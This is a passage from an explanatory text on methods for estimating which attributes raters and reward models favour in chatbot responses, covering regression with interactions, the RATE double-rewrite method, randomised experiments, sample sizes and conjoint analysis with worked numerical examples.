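Suppose raters value a response of L hundred words at −0.1(L − L*)², where the ideal L* is 1 for summaries and 6 for stories. Suppose also that responses average 350 words for both tasks and spread evenly around that average. A straight line fitted to these values gives length a weight of −0.5 per 100 words for summaries and +0.5 for stories. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the pooled weight is zero, so length seems not to matter. The weight is also near zero within each task if the chatbot has already learned to write summaries of about 100 words and stories of about 600.

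Adding a squared length term lets the analyst recover the ideal length. The formula expands to −0.1L² + 0.2L*L plus a constant, which cancels within a pair. The ideal length is therefore the linear weight divided by twice the size of the squared weight. This gives 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, or 100 words, for summaries and 1.2 / 0.2 = 6, or 600 words, for stories. Rater noise shrinks both weights by about the same factor, so the estimated ideal length stays about right.

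The analyst must square each response's length before subtracting. For responses of 500 and 300 words, with length measured in hundreds of words, this gives 25 − 9 = 16. Squaring the difference gives 4 whichever response comes first, so it can't help predict which response the rater prefers. Likewise, the interaction in the earlier example should enter as the first response's H × S minus the second's. A feature of the prompt, such as the task, multiplies the difference directly.

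### Evidence from eight domains

*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) tested whether weights vary with the subject. Five of its eight datasets came from Reddit and covered general questions, travel, food, law, and recommendations of books and films. A sixth held software questions from Stack Overflow. In these six, the preferred response had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. The last two were PKU, a safety dataset, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated.

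A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read batches of comparisons from half of each dataset and proposed attributes that might explain the choices. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 624 attributes. The 75 that turned up in at least four domains counted as shared, and the rest belonged to particular domains. Gemini then labelled the relevant attributes in each remaining comparison with 1, −1 or 0, depending on which response had more of each. The weights in domain d are

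β(d) = b + s(d)

where b is common to all domains and s(d) is the domain's deviation from it. A lasso penalty on both parts sets many weights to zero. The training objective also rewards predictions made from b alone, so that the common weights are useful in a new domain.

The researchers trained the model on 2,800 comparisons and tested it on 400, repeating this for 25 random splits. The table compares its accuracy with that of a regression that used only shared attributes, with the same weights everywhere.

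| Domain | Same weights everywhere | Weights vary by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Books and films | 60.7% | 67.1% |
| Software | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| Food | 56.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 67.1% | 71.6% |
| Travel | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| PKU (safety) | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| General | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Law | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Average | 62.3% | 65.5% |

The average gain of 3.2 points suggests that one set of weights is too few. But some of the gain may come from having more attributes, because the simpler regression also lacked the domain-specific ones, such as whether a response suggests changes to a recipe.

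The raters also changed with the subject. Most people who vote on software answers don't vote on recipes, so the weights may vary between communities and not within any one person. Calderon and colleagues also ran the analysis on eleven language-model judges and reward models, each of which judged all eight domains, and the average gain was only about half a point. A single rater, at least if it is a language model, may therefore vary its weights less than the human figures suggest.

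Comparing domains also raises the scale problem. If votes are noisier in one domain, all its weights shrink, and the model can fit this only with domain-specific deviations that look like differences in taste. How much of a weight counts as domain-specific also depends on the penalty on these deviations. For human preferences, raising the penalty cut the average number of deviations per domain from 53 to zero. Calderon and colleagues say that the leading attributes stay roughly the same across such settings, and they acknowledge that their method is linear and not causal.

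Accuracy and factuality received no weight in the human data, although they were among GPT-4o's leading attributes. The researchers suggest that non-experts favour responses that sound knowledgeable because they can't check the content. That is plausible, but expertise and depth of knowledge had large weights and are probably correlated with accuracy, so the lasso may have kept them and dropped accuracy. The data provide little evidence about length, because the upvoted and rejected responses in six of the eight domains had similar lengths by design.

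### Finding interactions

An analyst who suspects an interaction can add it to the regression as a column. This works well for a few interactions chosen in advance, such as safety with helpfulness or length with task. Testing every pair is harder, because k attributes form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The 24 attributes in the sycophancy regression form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, and Calderon and colleagues' 624 attributes form 194,376 pairs. If none of the 276 interactions were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 14 significant results.

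Fitting a separate regression for each task or domain lets every weight vary without having to specify interactions, but leaves less data for each regression. Calderon and colleagues fitted separate regressions on about 350 training comparisons each. Their average accuracy was 63.6%, 1.9 points below that of the model that combined common weights with deviations. The weights from separate regressions also differ in scale if the noise level differs between tasks or domains.

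A decision tree splits the data on one attribute at a time, and each later split can depend on the earlier ones. It can represent "safety first" naturally, by splitting on safety and then on helpfulness among pairs whose two responses are equally safe. When attributes are correlated, however, the choice of which one to split on may be nearly arbitrary. The tree also needs to treat the two responses alike. One way to do this is to train it on every comparison twice, once in each order, as Calderon and colleagues did with their regressions.

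Neural networks can capture interactions that the analyst has not specified in advance. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network with an additive model on 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide which pedestrians a self-driving car should spare. The data have more than 20 attributes with up to five levels each, which would give over 11,000 three-way interactions. The additive model predicted 71.9% of choices correctly and the network 78.9%, which suggests that much of people's behavior was not additive.

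On a much smaller dataset about cars, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 61.8% to 68.8%. But a measure of how well each model ranks the cases, whatever the cut-off between yes and no, barely changed (0.659 to 0.661), so the network may just have had a better cut-off. In PRISM, too, a more flexible model helped only a little. Non-additive preferences evidently matter more in some datasets than in others, though even a large interaction may improve overall accuracy only slightly if the relevant responses are rare.

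Rare combinations also make interactions hard to estimate by any method. In the ordinary data from the earlier example, only 5% of responses are unsafe. Both responses are unsafe in 25 of every 10,000 pairs, and only about 12 of those pairs differ in helpfulness. A separate regression for unsafe responses could use only those 12. A model with an interaction term can also use pairs with one unsafe response, but estimating the interaction as precisely as in the adversarial data would still take about five times as many comparisons.

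If no unsafe response in the data is helpful, the interaction H × S equals H for every response, and no amount of such data can separate their weights. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, questions about work usually get formal responses, and casual questions rarely do. Such data provide little evidence about whether people mind an informal tone more when the question is about work.

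## Rewriting responses to change one attribute

An analyst whose data contain too few short, accurate responses can create some by editing existing responses. The ideal edit produces a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ in only one attribute. If someone could double a response's length without changing anything else, both versions would be equally accurate and well structured. Neither the correlation between length and accuracy in the original data nor any unmeasured attribute would then confound the estimated weight of length.

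Editing thousands of responses by hand is slow, so RATE, a method from Reber and colleagues, uses a language model to do it. They used RATE to study reward models (also called preference models), which score responses in RLHF. A reward model can score any number of versions of a response at almost no cost.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Language models asked to change one attribute of a response also change others, even when the instruction says to change nothing else. The obvious method is to rewrite each response once and compare its score with the original's, but the difference then includes the effects of these unintended changes.

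In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant. The new version began "Great to see" and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the two versions makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, when the whole difference comes from the typos.

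RATE addresses this problem by rewriting the rewrite. When GPT-4o was asked to restore the opening vowel, it produced a review that began "It was great to see" and still had no typos. This second rewrite also scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites rather than using the original's score, which gives an effect of −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Some side effects change the content. When GPT-4o rewrote another review to start with a vowel, it turned the reviewer's girlfriend into "an ex-girlfriend", and it kept that change when it changed the opening back. In HH-RLHF, a chatbot had responded to a question about "task rabbit" by asking what the user meant. When told to make this response more positive, GPT-4o explained the Task Rabbit service instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite, back to negative, kept the explanation and scored 0.094. Comparing the original with the first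 rewrite would attribute 0.031 to positive sentiment, but most of that increase probably comes from answering the question. RATE compares the two rewrites, which gives an effect of 0.014.

### The formulas

Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. R(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and Re(y, w) is the result of asking the language model to rewrite y so that W becomes w. For a response that starts out with the attribute, RATE calculates

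δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

and for a response that starts out without it,

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Each δ is the score of a rewrite with the attribute minus the score of a rewrite without it. Averaging δ over the n₁ responses that had the attribute estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). Averaging over the n₀ responses that lacked it estimates the effect on the untreated (ATU). The average treatment effect (ATE) combines the two in proportion to the size of the groups:

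ATE = (n₁ × ATT + n₀ × ATU) / (n₁ + n₀)

The effects can differ a lot. Suppose a reward model gives a short response 0.3 more reward when it is lengthened, but the extra words in a long response add nothing. If 400 responses are long and 600 are short, the ATT is 0, the ATU is 0.3 and the ATE is 0.18. A developer needs the ATU to decide whether to lengthen short answers, and the ATT to decide whether to trim long ones.

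### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. First, rewriting errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may correct typos or tidy the formatting, as long as it does so equally often when adding the attribute and when removing it. Second, the effect of these errors on the reward does not depend on the attribute or on anything else in the response.

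The proof is short. By the first assumption, the side features of both rewrites, such as spelling and formatting, come from the same distribution. By the second, they contribute the same average amount c to the reward of each. If the rest of the response is worth r₁ with the attribute and r₀ without it, the expected difference is

(r₁ + c) − (r₀ + c) = r₁ − r₀

Additivity also means that this difference would be the same with the original's spelling and formatting, so it is the effect for the original response too.

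If additivity fails, RATE measures the effect in cleaned-up rewrites rather than in the original responses. Suppose a correct fact adds 1 point to a well-spelled response but only 0.2 to a misspelled one, and half of the original responses are misspelled. The average effect in the originals is 0.6, but GPT-4o corrects the spelling in every rewrite, so RATE returns 1.

The first assumption is harder to defend for an attribute like helpfulness, because a rewriter may add words when asked to make a response more helpful but leave the length unchanged when asked to make it less helpful. Suppose helpfulness adds 0.5 to a reward model's score and every 100 words add 0.2, so an extra 150 words add 0.3. The table gives the estimated effect of helpfulness, whose true value is always 0.5, for three rewriters with different side effects.

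| Side effect of rewriting | One rewrite, helpful originals | One rewrite, unhelpful originals | RATE, helpful originals | RATE, unhelpful originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects typos worth 0.3 in every original | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds 150 words when asked for more helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Adds 150 words for more, removes 150 for less | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

RATE fixes the typo problem completely, but with the rewriter in the second row, it only moves the error from the unhelpful originals to the helpful ones. The first rewrite of a helpful original makes it less helpful at the same length, and the second makes it more helpful but adds 150 words, so the comparison between the two rewrites includes the extra words. An unhelpful original gains 150 words in the first rewrite and keeps them in the second, so they cancel. With equal numbers of both kinds, the estimated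 ATE is 0.65 whether the analyst rewrites once or twice. With the rewriter in the third row, the error doesn't cancel for either kind.

(Whether the extra words are an error at all depends on what the instruction means by "helpful".)

The proof also requires that errors do not build up across rewrites. If each rewrite adds polish that raises the reward by 0.1, whichever way the attribute is changed, the first rewrite gains 0.1 and the second gains 0.2 in total. RATE then overstates the ATT by 0.1 and understates the ATU by 0.1.

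### Checking the rewrites

Reber and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of the original and twice-rewritten responses, since perfect rewrites would restore the original scores. When they did this for sentiment in HH-RLHF, the scores had shifted, which showed that GPT-4o was changing more than sentiment. But this check can't show whether RATE has corrected the problem. In the first two rows of the table, twice-rewritten responses score 0.3 above the originals, although RATE is right in one case and wrong in the other. In the third row, the second rewrite restores both the helpfulness and the length, so the scores match and the check detects no problem.

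Their other check is whether the estimate changes when the attributes are more strongly correlated in the data. This would also miss the third row, because RATE would return 0.8 at every correlation. Changes in length are easy to check by counting the words that each rewrite adds or removes. A more confident tone or a more careful structure is harder to check for.

*RewardExplainer* offers indirect evidence on whether it matters if a rewrite adds or removes an attribute. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which behaviours a reward model favours, then tested each prediction with single rewrites. They added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response of a pair and removed it from the higher-scoring one. In one of the best results, adding the behaviour raised the score for 65% of predictions, removing it lowered the score for 59%, and both happened for 48%. So about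 a quarter of the behaviours that raised the score when added did not lower it when removed.

Adding an attribute succeeded more often than removing one in 21 of the 24 combinations of method and reward model that He and colleagues report. This pattern would appear if the rewriter improved every text it rewrote, but also if the reward model really responded more to additions.

*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study language-model judges, notes that a rewrite can pass its filtering checks and still change the content being evaluated or another attribute. It requires only that these changes be small relative to the intended one. Even a small side effect may be too large if the intended attribute has a weak effect.

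### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they knew the true effect. One was the film reviews, where an opening vowel should make no difference. They varied the share of words they misspelled in the reviews that began with a vowel. As that share rose, the simple comparison of average scores and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the vowel's effect, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

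Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which should respond to whether a review is positive and not to its length. The researchers sampled the reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to 0%. As this correlation between length and sentiment rose, the simple comparison's estimate of the effect of length changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but became more negative, and the RATE estimate stayed near zero throughout.

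They also estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of a real reward model, ArmoRM, while making helpful responses increasingly complex. The true effect is unknown, but it should stay the same. RATE's estimates stayed nearly constant, while the simple comparison's rose.

These results are good evidence that RATE removes the influence of correlations in the data. They are weaker evidence that it estimates effect sizes correctly, because the known effects were all zero or close to it. The typos also make the test easier for RATE, since GPT-4o corrects them almost every time, whichever way it is changing the opening letter. A harder test would use a reward model that favors helpfulness by a known amount and a rewriter that adds length only when rewriting in one direction.

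### How much reward models care about length

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a standard test. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects than RATE. They suggest that the "length bias" reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

NCSOFT developed one of the models to correct several biases in an earlier reward model, FsfairX, including an apparent bias toward longer responses. According to RATE, length bias fell less than it appeared to, and NCSOFT's model may have started to penalise complexity.

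The paper prints eight randomly chosen length rewrites with their ArmoRM scores, which show how the two estimates differ. An answer about video games, written without capital letters, scored 0.117. A longer rewrite with proper capitals scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite brought the score to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, and 0.007 with RATE, which compares the two rewrites. Across the eight examples, the longer version scores higher by an average of 0.019 when one rewrite is compared with the original, and by 0.002 when the two rewrites are compared. Eight examples can't establish the size of the effect, but they fit the paper's overall finding.

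Part of the gap could also arise because RATE treats length only as "longer" or "shorter" and ignores the number of words. If GPT-4o adds 100 words when lengthening a short response and removes only 40 when shortening it again, RATE compares versions that differ by 40 words, while comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a difference of 100. RATE would then give a smaller estimate even if every word had the same effect on the score. Dividing each difference in score by the difference in words would correct for this if the effect of length is linear.

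Even if RATE's estimates are right, longer responses may still earn higher rewards in practice. The instruction was to change only the length, so RATE comes closer to estimating the direct effect of length than the total effect. In the painkiller example, the longer response won even though padding counted against it.

### When a regression gets it right

Rewriting responses is unnecessary if a regression on existing data gives the same answer, and in one study it nearly did. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. They fitted a logistic regression of the choices on features such as whether a number is prime or a name starts with a vowel.

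They then built minimal pairs, in which one feature differed and the others stayed as constant as possible, and had the models choose again. The regression predicted the win rates in these pairs well. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of 5 and 8 percentage points. They don't report these figures for cities.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers matched 200 items at random and showed each pair in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, for 20,000 choices per model. The same model judged every pair. Random matching prevented anyone's taste from influencing which items appeared together, and showing both orders prevented a preference for the first option from being mistaken for a preference for its features.

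The items were also very short. A three-digit number has few properties, and a formula can compute each of them without error, so omitted attributes and faulty labels were much less of a problem than for chatbot responses. Names carry associations that are harder to list, which may be why the regression did worse on them. Another language model's summaries of the reasoning behind choices between names (from an older list) often included cultural associations and a sense of "modernity". The regression could represent these only through features such as a name's popularity by decade.

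Minimal pairs were also easier to make with numbers than with paragraphs. Comparing 530 with 531 requires no rewriter, so there are no stray corrections to cancel. But some features can't change alone. A number is a multiple of 10 exactly when it is a multiple of both 2 and 5, so holding divisibility by 2 and by 5 constant also fixes divisibility by 10. Blumer and colleagues report that being a multiple of 10 raised the win rate by 31 to 35 points over a baseline of 50%. The pairs behind this figure must also have differed in divisibility by 2 or 5, so it is not the effect of one feature.

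In the original comparisons, multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. The raw win rates therefore predicted the minimal-pair results poorly, just as average scores predicted RATE's estimates poorly. Here the regression did much to separate the features' effects. Reber and colleagues compared RATE with average scores and single rewrites, but not with a regression that adjusted for complexity, spelling and formatting. Their results show that ignoring other attributes leads to error, but not how much of that error a good regression would have corrected.

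Individual weights can also be wrong even when the correlations are high. The study lists 12 features for numbers and 15 for names, and a few strong preferences, such as the one for larger numbers, can produce a high correlation by themselves. Longer names won between 48% and 56% of their comparisons, a preference weak enough for an error of 8 points to reverse.

The study is a good reason to trust regression on randomised pairs of simple items, but chatbot comparisons rarely meet these conditions. It is also a good reason to check regression results with minimal pairs where possible.

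### Rewrites as training data

Researchers also use rewrites to train preference models. In *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), a large language model rewrote Reddit comments at several levels of each of 19 attributes, such as formality, humour and respect for tradition. For each attribute, a small model learned to identify which of two versions had more of it. Both versions are rewrites, so changes the large model makes in every rewrite, such as correcting typos, should mostly cancel, as in RATE. But if the large model adds words whenever it makes a comment more formal, the small model may learn to label long comments as formal.

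Another model then learned from Reddit votes how much each attribute matters in each community. It predicted 84.9% of choices correctly across 45 communities, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier method. The rewrites improve the attribute labels, but the weights still come from observational votes. PrefPalette gives verbosity a high weight in a forum where historians answer questions, but longer answers there are probably also better researched. The researchers warn that the model may rely on spurious correlations, and say that no human annotators directly validated its attribute dimensions.

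*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses rewrites to train a reward model. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to raise or lower one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. The training data also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties, so that the reward model learns not to reward length or polish when neither answer is relevant.

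With one base model, this approach averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for the strongest alternative, mostly because of gains on safety and reasoning. The gains were smaller with some other base models, and accuracy on difficult chat questions sometimes fell. The theory assumes that rewrites are perfect and that qualities such as factuality do not affect superficial features such as length, although according to the paper's discussion, they can.

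This method can't estimate criterion weights, because the researchers decide in advance which version is better. If human raters cared little about factuality, a reward model trained on pairs labeled this way would still learn to reward it.

### A reward model is not a rater

An attribute's effect on a reward model's score can differ from its effect on human raters. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and accurate responses in the training data tend to be long. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward length, just as the robot-arm model learned to reward red cubes. Perfect rewrites would then show that extra words raise the model's score, even though length has no effect on the raters' choices.

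Rewriting can also underestimate how much a criterion matters to raters. Raters with medical training may reject a response because of a wrong dose that the reward model doesn't detect. Inserting the wrong dose into a correct response would barely change the reward model's score, so dose accuracy would seem not to matter. The language model doing the rewriting also can't correct a wrong dose if it lacks the right information.

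A developer who is about to train a chatbot on a reward model should measure the reward model's own preferences, although Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how these carry over to the chatbot's behaviour. A researcher who wants to learn how much people care about an attribute has to show the rewrites to people.

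## Randomised experiments with human raters

In a randomised experiment, a researcher prepares versions of a response that differ in a known way, such as length, and randomly assigns raters to versions. Raters who like long answers are then no more likely than anyone else to see one, so differences between raters can't explain why the longer version wins. Randomisation does not ensure that the versions differ only in length, which is usually harder to achieve.

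### Designing the experiment

The researcher first decides whether "longer" means more padding or more information. In the painkiller example, adding 200 words of padding lowered a short response's win rate to 40%, while adding 200 words that included the missing exception raised it to 62%. An experiment can measure both effects by comparing the short response with a padded version and with a more informative one.

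Next, the researcher crosses length with the other attributes of interest. For accuracy, they could write four responses to each prompt: a short and a long correct one, and a short and a long one with one fact made false. Short, accurate responses are then as common as long, accurate ones.

This design can separate weights that may be inseparable in existing data. In an earlier example, every accuracy point came with exactly 100 extra words, so the data determined only the sum of the two weights, 1.3. Suppose a planted error lowers accuracy by one point and the long versions have 100 extra words. The table shows how often raters would choose the first response under three ways of splitting the 1.3.

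| Comparison | Accuracy 0.9, length 0.4 | Accuracy 1.3, length 0 | Accuracy 0.2, length 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct against short with an error | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Correct against error, same length | 71% | 79% | 55% |
| Long against short, same accuracy | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Short and correct against long with an error | 62% | 79% | 29% |

The original data contained only comparisons like those in the top row, where all three splits predict the same result. We can distinguish the splits by using comparisons like those in the other rows.

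The researcher should also randomise which prompt a rater gets, which two versions the rater sees, and which appears on the left. If raters write their own prompts, the researcher can still randomise the versions, and the result is the average effect on the prompts people write for themselves. It also helps to keep the size of the difference between versions the same in every pair. In the earlier example of doctors and jargon, pooling would have given the correct average if every pair had differed equally in jargon.

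Both versions in a pair should go through the same editing. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's framework, one response can be a model's ordinary output while the other comes from a source the researcher controls. But comparing an original with a rewrite also measures the effect of any typos the rewriter corrected, which is why RATE compares two rewrites.

Separate raters then check what changed, without knowing what the researcher meant to change. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides evidence that these raters should not also be the ones who give preferences. In the study, crowdworkers marked errors in responses, some of which answered a different prompt from the one shown. Workers marked these off-topic responses as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Workers who had just marked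 errors also gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of workers who had not.

Some attributes are hard to check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. Planting errors helps because the researcher already knows where they are.

The analysis can simply count how often raters preferred the long version to the short one of equal accuracy. It should use the versions as assigned, even if a few "long" responses came out short. Prompts where rewriting fails may be unusual, so dropping them changes which prompts the result applies to. Dropping responses from only one side can undo the randomisation.

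### How many comparisons

If length has no effect, the longer version should win half the time. To detect a true win rate of p with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect), the experiment needs about

n = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − 0.5)²

independent comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
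| 53% | 2,180 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Choices by the same rater are not independent if raters differ in taste. Suppose the long version's win rate varies between raters with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and each rater makes ten choices. Two choices by the same rater then have a correlation of about 0.05, which multiplies the required number of choices by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Detecting a 55% win rate therefore takes about 1,130 choices by 113 raters, instead of one choice each by 780 raters.

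Too few prompts can be a worse problem than too few raters. Detecting a 55% win rate requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with 20 prompts has a standard error of at least 3.4 points, however many raters take part. Detecting the 55% win rate would then require at least 71 prompts.

Careless raters also increase the required sample. If a fifth of choices are random clicks, a 55% win rate falls to 54%, and the experiment needs about 1,220 comparisons instead of 780. Testing whether length matters more in accurate responses than in inaccurate ones takes about four times as many comparisons as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

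### Conjoint analysis and the AMCE

With more than a few attributes, there are too many combinations to write and compare them all. Conjoint analysis, which marketing researchers introduced in the early 1970s, describes each option by several attributes and varies them all at once. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out what a fully randomised version identifies in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014).

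In one experiment, 311 people each made six choices between two imaginary presidential candidates. Each candidate had eight randomly assigned attributes, such as religion, income and military service. The participants saw at most 3,732 of the 186,624 possible candidates, far too few to learn how people respond to each one. But random assignment gave the candidates with and without military service the same mix of other attributes, apart from chance differences. The difference in how often people chose the two groups therefore estimates the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of military service.

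The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the option's other attributes and the alternatives it faces. Suppose separate coin tosses set the length and accuracy of each response, and raters have weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on length. They choose 54.5% of long responses and 45.5% of short ones, so the AMCE of length is 9 percentage points. The same raters would choose a long response over a short one of equal accuracy 60% of the time.

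When an attribute has two equally common levels, the AMCE equals its average head-to-head win rate minus 50 percentage points. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, cite an analysis of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments in which the median AMCE was 5 percentage points. That corresponds to a 55% win rate, so detecting it takes about 780 pairs that differ in the attribute. Only half the pairs in a fully randomised design would differ, so the study needs about 1,560 pairs in total.

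Hainmueller and colleagues make three assumptions: a choice doesn't depend on the pairs someone saw earlier, it doesn't depend on which option comes first, and the attributes people see are unrelated to the choices they would make. Randomisation ensures only the last of these. The assumption about earlier pairs could easily fail for chatbot responses, since someone who has just read a detailed answer may find the next one thin. A researcher can test for this by comparing first choices with later ones, or avoid it by showing each person a single pair.

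Every combination under study must also have a chance of appearing. In a second experiment, about immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded implausible combinations, such as a doctor without a college education, so the experiment could not estimate effects for them. Likewise, an experiment on response length and number of facts cannot include a 20-word response containing 15 facts, because nobody can write one.

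Unlike logistic weights, the AMCE can be estimated without assuming a formula for how people decide. They may add up attributes, apply thresholds or put safety first, and the difference between the averages is still an unbiased estimate.

The AMCE depends on the distribution of the other attributes. Suppose extra length raises the chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points when a response is accurate and lowers it by 6 when it isn't. The AMCE of length is +2 points if half the responses are accurate, +8.4 if 90% are, and −2.8 if only 20% are. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that the analyst can choose the distribution, provided the experiment covers every combination in it. A researcher could therefore show raters equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate responses, then reweight the results to match the proportion of accurate responses a chatbot produces.

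The AMCE of length depends on the other attributes even if raters simply add the attributes up. If a planted error lowers accuracy by four points instead of one, the AMCE of length falls from 9 to 5.5 percentage points, although the weight on length is still 0.4. Raters then pick the more accurate option in nearly every pair that differs in accuracy, so length affects fewer choices.

### Weighing accuracy against other criteria

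In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) used a conjoint experiment to weigh a system's accuracy against other criteria. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two AI hiring systems eight times. The systems differed in how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, in whether a person made the decision, and in four safeguards.

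| Change | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

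In real hiring, systems with human involvement may make more or fewer errors than those without it. This experiment randomised human involvement and the stated error rate independently, so a difference in the stated error rate can't explain the effect of human involvement.

The researchers also asked whether people value human review only because it corrects errors. If so, review should matter more when errors are more common. They decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points across the range of error rates would be negligible, and the 90% interval for the change lay within that limit. This is stronger evidence of a negligible change than a non-significant result, which a small experiment can produce even when there is an effect. In a study of length, if the true win rate is exactly 50%, showing that it lies within 5 points of that value would take about 860 comparisons, and showing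 that it lies within 3 points would take about 2,380.

Wang and colleagues caution that a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE) does not mean that most raters prefer the attribute. Suppose extra length makes 60% of raters 4 percentage points less likely to choose a response and the other 40% 15 percentage points more likely. The AMCE is then +3.6 percentage points, although most raters dislike extra length. Comparing AMCEs also cannot show how many words are worth one accuracy point, which a ratio of logistic weights can.

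The participants in this study read each system's error rate in a table, but someone reading a chatbot's answer has to notice the errors themselves. A conjoint table can therefore show how much people value accuracy when they know about it, but not how they respond to errors they may miss.

Conjoint experiments can show raters full texts instead of tables of attributes. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a free platform on which a language model writes a short text for each combination of attributes. Brauner notes that tables may lead people to judge attributes one by one, or to ignore some of them. The platform stores the prompts and the texts because the same prompt can give different results after a model update. In the demonstration, 55 participants saw generated images of care robots, so it doesn't show how faithfully generated texts follow their attributes.

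### What readers infer

Changing one attribute in a description can also change what readers believe about other attributes. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The basic version told some readers that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and was otherwise identical. Readers told that it was a democracy were also more likely to believe that it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. The two groups differed on all ten background beliefs tested, so this version could not show how much democracy itself affected support for an attack.

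Raters who can't check a chatbot's medical answer may assume that a longer one is better informed, because longer answers often are. Whether this assumption biases the estimated effect of length depends on what the researcher wants to know. A developer who worries that raters prefer padded answers should include the effect of this assumption, because users may assume the same thing. But a researcher who asks whether people like length for its own sake has to exclude it.

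Dafoe and colleagues recommend testing whether such beliefs shift. To test this for length, a separate group could read two equally accurate answers of different lengths and say which is more likely to be correct. If they usually pick the longer one, length is affecting their beliefs about accuracy.

They also compared three ways of preventing the problem. Asking readers to think about the situation in the abstract did not help. Adding details about the country's trade and alliances reduced the differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. A story in which an accident determined the type of government worked best. In it, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either died, leading to a military takeover, or survived.

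In an experiment on length, the researcher could tell raters that experts had found the same number of errors in both answers. The researcher could also explain that a coin toss had set each answer's word limit. Stating the odds seems important, because in one test where a lottery assigned childcare places, some background beliefs still shifted, possibly because readers guessed at different chances of winning. Explanations like these also make the experiment less like ordinary chatbot use.

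### What else changes in the text

Varying one attribute can also change other attributes of the text itself. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that randomly assigning texts is not enough to identify the effect of one attribute, because unmeasured features of the texts can confound it.

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to make responses warmer. The warm versions agree with the user's opinion 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the neutral versions, and nobody measures agreement. If agreement raises the chance of being chosen by 15 points, warmth will seem to add 3 points even if raters don't care about it. Assigning the texts at random doesn't help, and a larger experiment would only make the false effect more statistically significant. People checking the texts would find the problem if the researcher asked them about agreement. Using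 several writers or language models would also help, since they may not all introduce the same side effect.

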